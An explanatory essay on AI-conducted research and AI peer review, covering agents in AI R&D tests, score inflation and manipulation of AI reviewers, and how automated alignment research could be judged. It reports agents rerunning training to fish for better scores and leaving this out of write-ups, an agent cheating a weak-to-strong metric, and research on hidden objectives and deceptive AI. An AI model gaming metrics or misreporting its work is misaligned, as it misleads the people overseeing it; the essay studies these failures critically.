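*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the agents were less candid. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours on graphics processors. It compared their methods with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

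Both models reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated almost identical training runs and used the best results. If a method's scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, even if the method is useless. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention its own. Both also described their methods there at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

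Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method, but never named the method.

Different instructions may explain why these agents exaggerated and those in the other study did not. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a number, and repeating runs could raise their result. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to write a good paper, which could report a negative result. In both studies, readers needed the agents' logs to know what had happened. The write-ups alone would not have shown how often Sol repeated its runs.

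### How AI errors differ from an outsider's

The checklists by Baez, Carroll and Aaronson describe people who have taught themselves a subject and missed much of it. AI-written work fails differently.

| What a reader looks at | Warning signs in an outsider's paper | AI-written work in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | The author ignores it or mostly cites their own | The model knows the field but may leave out the paper that supplied the main idea |
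| Vocabulary | Capital letters, or theories named after the author | Plausible technical terms, sometimes for an old method |
| Size of the claim | A revolution in physics or a famous problem solved | Usually a modest improvement or a cautious negative result |
| Main fault | Often visible in outline, such as a conflict with a known theorem | Poorly chosen data, weak comparisons or unreported reruns |

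Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". The two rejected NeurIPS-style papers lacked that sheen, so neither awkward nor smooth writing proves that a person wrote or checked a paper.

One of the best quick cues in Carroll's list is a paragraph that acknowledges the obvious objection. This cue is weaker for research written by AI, because a language model can write that paragraph whether or not the paper has an answer. The agents in the personas project filled their paper with replies to possible objections but did not resolve the main one.

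The more useful questions take longer, such as how many runs the author made, why the paper uses these data and not others, and which earlier paper comes closest to the central step. People also cherry-pick results and forget to cite their sources. But somebody who has spent a year on an experiment can usually answer such questions, while a person who submits a model's work without reading it may not be able to.

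### The cost of refusing everything

Most of these failures involve models that newer ones have replaced. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well 20 models could design experiments and learn from the results on eight AI research problems. A separate agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. To match the score of the best human expert on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the expert and cost about a thirtieth as much.

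By that measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved much more steadily. Sherburn's test required the models to design experiments, which the agents running on Opus 4.8 had done badly a few months earlier. It did not require them to choose a question worth asking, because Sherburn gave them the problems. Readers who still mark AI proposals down by two points are using a correction from 2024 that was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proposals.

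AI has also produced major correct results, including machine-checked proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Smaller results arrive in forms that a busy specialist could easily ignore. The Decoder describes how a researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to overturn a common assumption about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This statistical method, from a paper with more than 130,000 citations, limits the share of false positives among scientists' discoveries. Experts had assumed for years that it would also work for a common kind of correlated data, but nobody had proved it. The AI helped construct a case where the share of false positives exceeds the limit, and simulations confirmed it.

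A statistician who refused all AI-written work would have missed this claim, even though a simulation can test it much faster than a person can check a long proof. The p × V rule can be used to estimate roughly what such a refusal now gives up. If one in 1,000 proofs from strangers is right and each takes 20 hours to read, reading them is worthwhile only when a correct proof is worth more than 20,000 hours. At the 3% success rate in *FrontierMath Erdős* and the same reading time, reading even unfiltered AI attempts would be worthwhile once a solution was worth about 670 hours.

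## How do AI reviewers judge research, and what misleads them?

An AI reviewer can read a whole paper for less than a dollar. That almost removes c, the cost of reading in the p × V rule, so even a specialist who receives too many claims to read could have every one read to the end. But the AI's opinions help with triage only if it rates good papers higher than bad ones.

### From a PDF to a verdict

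The simplest AI reviewer is a language model with a long prompt. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used one to review papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. They told the model to keep "incredibly high standards" and to consider soundness, clarity, significance, originality, reproducibility, limitations and citations. The model filled in the conference's form, giving a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating from 1 to 10. A 4 meant just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 just above it and an 8 a good paper.

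Larger systems divide the work into passes. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the one they built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. It examines a paper's framing of the problem, then its presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model can run Python code when it checks experiments and correctness, and search the web when it considers significance. The system then merges the findings into one review, criticises that review and revises it.

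The reviews of each paper also have to be combined. A program can average the scores, another model can merge the comments, or an editor can read all the reviews. AAAI-26 left this to senior committee members, who read the AI reviews alongside at least two human reviews of each paper. The AI reviews contained no scores.

### Why agreement with people is a weak test

Developers often test an AI reviewer by comparing its scores with human scores, which are noisy. At ICLR 2026, the scores that two reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.18. If reviewers' errors are independent, even a perfect judge of the quality they are all trying to measure would have a correlation of only √0.18, or about 0.42, with a single reviewer's scores. A low correlation may therefore be partly due to noise in the human scores.

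A high correlation with human scores wouldn't prove much either. The programs that judged papers by how their pages looked could predict acceptance without understanding the text, and a language model might match those scores by responding to the same polish.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each criticism in a review instead. By their ratings, GPT-5.2's reviews were at least as good as those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

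### High marks for nearly everyone

Even when instructed to keep high standards, GPT-5.1 gave a random sample of 60 ICLR papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, while human reviewers gave them 4.3.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found the same inflation on a much larger scale. They collected about 28,000 papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes reviews, and had nine open-weight models (ones anyone can download) score the full texts. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, and their correlation with human scores was about 0.15. The models' confidence ratings were 8 or 9 out of 10 whether or not their scores were close to the human ones.

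Akella and colleagues put the inflation at 3 to 5 points, which looks too high because the models' scores differed from the human ones by only 2.1 to 3.4 points on average, and the average inflation cannot exceed the average difference. The gap was largest, at 4.5 to 6.2 points, on papers that people rated 3 or lower, and was only about a point on papers rated 7 or higher. A program that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the models recognise good papers.

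If an AI reviewer scores every paper two points too high, an editor can easily correct this by subtracting two points from each score, which doesn't change the ranking. With a stricter prompt and more reasoning, one model's average error fell from 1.9 points to 1.1, but its ranking of the papers came no closer to the human ranking.

The models did better when Akella and colleagues compared their scores with citations five years after publication. The best model's scores correlated with citations at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for human scores. The model's scores may reflect something useful that human reviewers miss. The difference may also be chance, since a follow-up test of that model on the same collection covered only 339 papers. The papers were also at least five years old, so the models could have learned from their training data which ones became famous.

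### Reviewers that repeat themselves

To see whether AI reviewers notice different things, Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its language and content, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for AI reviews. The gap widened when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, with averages of 0.66 for human reviews and 0.84 for AI reviews.

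AI reviews of different papers also resembled one another more than human reviews did. The average similarity was 0.47 for human reviews, 0.55 for Claude's and 0.65 for GPT-5.1's. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in more than a fifth of its reviews.

Some of this sameness came from using one prompt for everything. Baumann and colleagues also examined all 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received. A commercial detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated, and these presumably came from many different prompts. No phrase appeared in more than 1% of the AI-labelled reviews, and their average similarity was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The difference is real but small, and reviews with similar language can make different criticisms.

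In the same data, human scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted better than AI scores did. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted one had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. But the committee used those human scores to make its decisions, and most papers' human averages drew on more reviews than their AI averages. Among papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the gap narrowed to 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores.

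### Ten reviews that count as two

Averaging removes errors that differ between reviewers and leaves the ones they share. Suppose each review misses a paper's true score by about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average of nine reviews misses by 2/√9, or about 0.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average still misses by 1.5 points. In general, k reviews whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

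k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, nine reviews are worth 1.8, and even a million are worth only two.

In the sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The table uses the measured correlations to estimate, more roughly, how well an average of several real reviews would predict the score of one more human reviewer.

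| Reviews averaged | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.42 | 0.21 |

By one estimate, a single AI review is nearly as informative as a single human review, but ten AI reviews are less informative than three human ones. The estimate uses human opinion as the standard, so AI reviewers get no credit for noticing anything true that people overlook. It also assumes that the ten AI reviews come from models that differ from each other as much as GPT-5.1 and Claude do.

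Running one model ten times should help even less. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of papers the same score in all ten runs. A model that departed from its usual score only once in 18 runs would get the same result, which is more consistent than the 56.5% figure may suggest. An editor who saw ten nearly identical scores might take them for strong confirmation, when they mostly show that the model is consistent.

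### A higher score for the same experiments

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether rewriting alone could raise a paper's score. They gave a language model each of the 60 papers with its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper to score higher, without running new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. The edits added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust".

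Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores rose by at least a point after rewriting. Most of the changes were to wording, but one rewrite had added invented experimental results and another a theorem without a proof. The AI reviewer did not penalise the made-up content in either case, which is a more serious failure than being swayed by wording.

An increase of 0.45 is less than a quarter of the distance between "marginally below" and "marginally above" the threshold, so it would matter mainly for borderline papers. No human reviewers scored the rewrites, so we don't know whether the rewrites would have swayed people less. A rewrite cost about 25 cents for strong and weak papers alike, so by Spence's reasoning the extra points don't signal which papers are strong.

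Authors can also get AI criticism before submitting. In January 2026 ICML, another machine-learning conference, offered private feedback from a Google tool, which processed about 4,500 papers. Such feedback can help honest authors find mistakes, but it also makes any similar tool less useful for screening, because an author can keep revising until the tool reports no more problems.

Some researchers suspect that AI reviewers favour AI-written text. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences and at first saw an apparent systematic difference in how LLM-assisted reviews treated LLM-assisted papers. Such a difference can arise without favouritism if AI reviewers are lenient towards all weak papers and LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average.

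AI reviewers have recommended accepting fabricated papers at high rates, often while noting integrity concerns. An editor who sorted submissions by AI score would never see those concerns, so someone needs to read the comments even when the score is high.

### What happened at real conferences

AAAI-26 used AI to review all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

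Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and it can't show whether the AI reviews led the conference to accept better papers.

ICLR 2025 used AI to improve human reviews, not to write reviews itself. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested ways to make a reviewer's vague comments more specific. Further copies merged the suggestions, removed petty or inaccurate ones and formatted the rest. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The feedback pointed to a table in the submission that had the answer, and the reviewer replaced the question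 with a more precise one.

The researchers randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for this feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected. Two researchers compared old and new versions of 100 reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

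The organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference in scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. However, 22.5% of the survey respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM anyway, which would hide part of any effect. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that compares reviewers with no LLM help, open-ended help or structured help.

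### Checking a claim or forming an impression

A model can rerun a calculation, run code, recompute a statistic or look up a reference, but it has no comparable way to test whether a question matters. Biswas and colleagues tested which weaknesses the AAAI-26 review system could find by using an LLM to plant 783 of them in papers the conference had accepted a year earlier.

| Where the weakness was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Tool for that pass |
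|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | Python |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% | Python |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% | None |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | None |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | Web search |

The system did best on weaknesses it could check and worst on significance. Survey respondents complained most often about its judgement of novelty and importance. The tools don't explain all the improvement, because the largest gain came in the framing pass, which had no tools. The significance pass found 53% of the significance weaknesses, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system lost some of its findings when it merged them.

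These rates are higher than those of human reviewers in the medical journals' tests, who found a third or less of the major errors, but the papers and errors were too different for a fair comparison. In addition, an LLM decided whether each review had found the weakness, and weaknesses planted by one model may be easy for another to spot.

The test did not count false alarms either. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates of up to 35% for current error-finding tools. CMU's system made 4.7 criticisms per paper, of which 95.5% were valid. Two public rivals made 11.1 and 18.6, of which 60% and 58% were valid. The rivals made more valid criticisms per paper, about 7 and 11 against 4.5, but an editor would also have had to reject about 4 or 8 invalid ones.

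A specialist can often expose a false alarm about a proof or a program quickly by checking the specific line being criticized. AI reviewers are therefore more useful for finding objections than for approving papers, since a verdict that a 100-page proof is sound gives the specialist no particular line to check.

### Better comments than paid experts

The study most favourable to AI reviewers so far also concerns comments. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors before they submit to a journal. These reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better.

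Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it also had the manuscript. Because AI judges may favor AI prose, three former journal editors each compared ten of the pairs blind, and they also preferred the AI review in most cases. The AI reviews had about a third the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims and contained no invented sources.

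Other comparisons of human and AI reviews conflict. Dolan describes a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. He also describes a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Differences between the models could explain some of the disagreement.

King and Worthington's result is good evidence that a recent model can help an author improve a paper. It doesn't show whether the model can pick the papers worth publishing, because the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard. Turner (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* and argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor.

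### Do AI reviewers mark down unorthodox work?

Nesseler (2026) argues for the claim in the paper's title, *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*. In *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) warn that machine reviewers may favour research that fits familiar patterns. However, their experiments test how to detect AI-written reviews, not how those reviews treat unusual papers.

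In one of the few measurements, Akella and colleagues compared human and AI review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier research it built on. The correlation with this index was −0.09 for human scores and −0.21 for the best model's scores. Models also gave slightly higher scores to papers with conventional combinations of references, while human reviewers gave them slightly lower scores.

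This evidence is weak. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. Papers with few references tend to score higher on the disruption index, because later authors have less chance of citing those references too. A model that rewards a thorough bibliography would therefore look biased against disruptive work. The index also measures how later researchers used a paper, not whether the paper contradicted what experts believed when it appeared.

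A direct test would give AI reviewers sound papers that experts doubted at the time, along with flawed papers making equally surprising claims. Old examples such as Polanyi's theory of adsorption won't work, because the models' training data already includes the outcome. The proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 would be a better choice, because it surprised many specialists and a model whose training ended before the proof appeared could review the paper without its Lean code.

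## How can AI-written alignment research be judged when no test settles it?

Lean settled whether the matrix multiplication proof is correct. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, often has no comparable test. Many of its questions concern systems far more capable than today's, and nobody can safely build a dangerous one to test an argument about it.

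AI developers still hope to hand much of this research to AI. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes how a new OpenAI team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to work out how to align superintelligent systems, within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and Leike moved to Anthropic, but the idea survived. It depends on someone being able to tell whether the AI's research is good.

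### A number, an experiment or an argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | What an evaluator asks | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did a precise measure improve? | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | Was the experiment useful, and does the explanation fit the data? | Showing that a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned more broadly |
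| Conceptual research | Does the argument survive thought and debate? | Explaining how an AI might come to deceive its developers, before any system exists that could |

The third kind, conceptual research, can draw on data, but no experiment or formal proof can decide the question by the time people need an answer. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. An argument can change category when experiments become possible. Researchers discussed deceptive AI for years before they had models capable enough for experiments on it.

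Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement when they can run experiments, and alignment researchers can run theirs at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual work, because philosophers and political thinkers disagree for generations. He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He tentatively thinks that getting as far as a trustworthy AI researcher may not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

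Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without any intention to deceive. They blame "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is choosing what to measure. Developers can't give a very capable AI the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure a proxy, such as honesty, and the result can mislead them.

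An assessment can also go wrong in how it combines results. Suppose five safety tests each catch 80% of dangerous models. If they fail independently, a dangerous model has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing all five. If they all rely on the same proxy and miss the same models, the chance is 1 in 5. An assessment that wrongly assumed independence would understate this risk by a factor of about 600, even if every individual result were correct.

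### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Leike thinks people can supervise AIs that do research because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. There are exceptions (encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption), but Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the rule holds for academic research, including alignment research. If so, people could reward an AI for good research that they could not have done themselves, or not as quickly.

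A commenter on Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, adds that the field has no feedback to expose the mistake in time. He compares AI research with AI-generated pictures of "baby peacocks", which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell. Similarly, nobody will be able to observe a superintelligence before having to align it. In a passage quoted under Abram Demski's post *Anti slop interventions*, Wentworth describes a laboratory that "implements the non-solution" and speeds up its AI's self-improvement before anyone notices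 the problem is still unsolved.

The two sides disagree partly about how good the judging has to be. One respondent to the objection distinguished the claim that evaluation is easier from the much stronger claim that people would almost never accept a bad proposal. The respondent doubted the stronger claim but thought it might hold for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research. The respondent also argued that accepting a bad proposal matters far more here than rejecting a good one, because an AI can always write more proposals.

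Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are sound. Reviewers approve half of the sound ones and 5% of the others, so they approve 10 sound proposals and 49 unsound ones. If the AI writes ten times as many, they approve 100 sound proposals and 490 unsound ones. The extra computing makes up for the sound proposals they missed, but about five out of six approvals are still mistakes.

Acting on a result also requires more confidence than reading about it. If V is the value of relying on a correct result and L the loss from relying on a wrong one, relying on it pays when

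p × V > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p > L / (V + L).

A specialist might sensibly read a paper with a 1% chance of being right, but a developer would need much better odds before trusting it to keep a powerful AI safe. If the loss from trusting a wrong paper is 99 times the value of trusting a right one, the chance that the paper is right must exceed 99% for trusting it to be worthwhile.

### What human reviewers have shown

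Experience with human review supports Leike's basic claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Reviewers can read in hours a paper that took months to write, and they are better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. Specialists needed only about a week to find the main faults in Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP.

It gives much less support to the stronger claim. Reviewers missed most of the major errors planted in medical papers, and a single undetected error can make a safety argument fail.

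Despite Goodhart's law, picking the top-scoring proposal still gets us better work than picking at random, but the work will probably be much less good than its score suggests. The best-scoring of 1,000 proposals will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If a single review has a reliability of 0.34, the average for journals, we should expect about 1.1 of those 3.2 to reflect quality and the rest to be luck.

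That calculation assumes reviewers' errors are random. If reviewers share a weakness, an AI trained on their approval can learn to exploit it every time. Reviewers overrated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's research proposals even though nobody had trained it to please them, and the mistake was discovered only when other researchers carried out the ideas. This supports Carlsmith's distinction, because conceptual research has no later test to correct reviewers' first impressions.

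Carlsmith points out that people judge an output partly by the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, a researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but may have less evidence that an AI is. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so developers who want AI to match the best human work must first decide whose opinion counts.

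### Three experiments with AI researchers

Anthropic tested AI on the measurable kind of alignment research and reported the results in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The weak model stood in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Success meant recovering the performance that the strong model loses by learning from a poor teacher:

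gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75. Human researchers reached 0.23 after a week on four known methods. The Claude copies reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

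Their best method then scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on new programming problems, but it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. One copy had also cheated by telling the strong model to choose the most common answer, which bypassed the weak teacher. Judging by the score alone would have rewarded this, so people still had to look at how the method worked.

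An earlier experiment used a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which three of four human teams had identified. In July 2025 the company reported that an AI agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Because the researchers already knew the objective, they could count failures as well as successes, which they couldn't do when investigating a model whose goals nobody knew.

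In the third experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the personas project, and one of the original researchers rejected the paper the agent wrote. In each experiment, the judges could compare the work with a score, a planted objective or months of their own research. They would have none of these when judging a new argument about what superintelligent systems will do.

### LessWrong's rules for strangers and machines

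People submit many such arguments to LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and discuss informal work. Its staff review every new user's first submission. In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator describes this review as a choice between accepting and rejecting, with unavoidable trade-offs, and concludes that the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, another moderator explains that the team has little time for each post and asks newcomers to make their main point clear in about three sentences.

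LessWrong also publishes the submissions it rejects, usually with a reason. Common reasons in the *Rejected Content Section* include ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an introduction that doesn't make the point clear. Authors and readers can challenge a decision. Previously, moderators either let weak posts through for users to vote down or blocked them privately.

The public log comes closer to MacIver's proposal for checking rejects than any journal's practice does. But it depends on volunteers to read the rejected posts, and one user who did so reported that "now my eyes hurt". Volunteers are also more likely to notice a clear, conventional post among the rejects than a good idea written in strange language.

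In 2025 LessWrong banned AI-written text from first submissions and told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, verify everything and avoid the usual chatbot style. In 2026 it admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on others. Authors can now include AI-written text in a labelled block. Software rejects a post if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector, even if the author is an established user.

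The stated reason for the rule is that readers treat a post as testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim shouldn't have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and they don't really believe it. In Carlsmith's terms, the rule protects evidence about the process, because the words show what a particular person thinks.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected because he dictates drafts, has an LLM tidy them and edits the result. He feared that a label would lead readers to skip good work. Moderators replied that his posts were fine, and the detector gave all four of his examples a score of zero. But one moderator added that even respected users often misjudge whether they stand behind AI-edited text.

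Another user complained that the rule would discourage automated alignment research, since its authors would have to do good work and then persuade people to read something with an AI label. A moderator answered that LLMs could not yet do such research on their own, and that when they could, most of it would come from the large AI companies first. The rule does allow people to use AI for the research if they write the text themselves. This is a modest burden for someone who understands the result, but it means that an AI's idea is first screened by whether a person is willing to write it up.

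The EA Forum (2026), a similar site for the effective altruism movement, now labels posts automatically by their detector score. It had asked authors to disclose AI use, but some disclosed trivial help while others falsely claimed to have substantially edited generated posts. Both sites use the detector to identify whether a person or an AI wrote the text, which is weak evidence of whether an argument is right.

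### Christiano and Landry

LessWrong users were arguing about how to treat an outsider's work before AI-written posts became common. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems designer, claims that no one can keep a sufficiently general and self-sustaining AI safe for humans in the long run. A commenter on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* took the key premise to be that machines and humans need different environments. As Landry's collaborator Remmelt Ellen presents it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

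1. Artificial hardware needs conditions that people can't survive, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
2. Machines that maintain themselves no longer depend on human workers, so the economy stops forcing them to keep people alive.
3. Over time, the versions that spread are those that change their surroundings to suit themselves.
4. No control system can predict and correct enough of the consequences to prevent this.

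Ellen urged alignment researchers to listen patiently. He had needed months of questions, including a three-hour call, to follow the argument, and each of the seven summaries he had written needed further explanation.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, read some of Landry's writing and explained why he would not read more. In one essay, Landry wrote that it was possible to know with complete certainty that safe AI was impossible, and compared the essay's method to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem. Christiano knew both and wanted to see an argument of that type, but found "no mathematical meat here at all". He objected to calling an informal argument a proof. He also thought the reasoning would apply equally to having a child, whose long-term effects nobody can predict either. He thought scientists in general would probably consider the writing "crankery", but allowed that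 this might be a blind spot of theirs.

Ellen replied that Christiano had read one overview and criticised it for lacking the full proof. He argued that, by that standard, a specialist might have dismissed an outline of Gödel's work. He answered the comparison with children by pointing to the first premise, since a child needs the same environment as other people. He also saw a double standard, because the community had accepted without proof Christiano's statement that it felt as if avoiding the worst misalignment should be possible.

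Christiano's refusal was reasonable triage. Landry's underlying book runs to 517 pages and uses ordinary technical words in unusual senses, so c was very large, and the essay gave little reason to raise p. Asking whether the argument would also rule out having children was a proper test of its content, and Christiano's public explanation gave Ellen something to answer. The comparison to Gödel is weak because John von Neumann quickly saw the importance of Gödel's first theorem when Gödel briefly announced it in 1930. But Christiano's reading could not show that Landry's conclusion was false, and Ellen was right that "this sounds like a crank" is mostly evidence about the presentation.

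Later exchanges made more progress. Ellen stopped using the word "proof", and Landry began working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model. A critic who had read about 50 pages asked why failures would build up until everyone died, given that people and machines in semiconductor factories notice and correct errors. Ellen answered that factories must keep their workers alive, whereas self-sustaining machines would not have to. The critic also doubted that an argument about evolution could justify 99% confidence, since respected scientists often get such arguments wrong. Other readers can assess these disagreements about particular premises without learning Landry's system.

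### Smaller questions, opposing advocates and hidden answers

Breaking an argument into parts makes this kind of progress easier, and Carlsmith lists it among several ways AI could help people evaluate research. One model could separate the premises, others could look for evidence on each, and a person could concentrate on the weakest. Breaking up the argument also exposes overconfidence. If Landry's conclusion needs all four steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 66% chance. For the whole argument to reach 99%, each step would need about 99.75%.

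Splitting an evaluation into parts fails if the error lies in how the parts fit together, or if none of the reviewers understands the subject. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however small each person's task was.

Debate gives two AI systems opposite sides of a question and asks a less knowledgeable judge to decide. The system arguing for the truth is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, people judged questions about stories they could not read in full. They were right 84% of the time after hearing two human debaters, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But the debaters could quote the story to settle disputed points, and an argument about future AI has no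 text to quote. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot and both miss the decisive objection.

Researchers can test how well such aids work on questions whose answers they know but keep from the judges and the AI. Carlsmith suggests taking recent results in string theory that a model has not seen and asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. If the physicists succeed, the method has let people obtain good research in a subject they can't judge directly.

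For conceptual work, he suggests several substitutes:

- narrow questions in philosophy on which specialists mostly agree
- forecasts of events after the model's training data ends
- philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes that researchers have planted
- simulated societies, whose future the researchers can discover by running the program

Planting mistakes in papers would show directly how often reviewers accept flawed work, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones. Forecasts can be checked against real outcomes, but mostly those in the near future.

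All these tests depend on results carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Researchers can study this by training a model on easy problems and checking whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still grade. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for them to grade. This inference fails if a model behaves well only on questions that people can check, so Carlsmith regards detecting deliberate deception as an especially important part of judging an AI's research.
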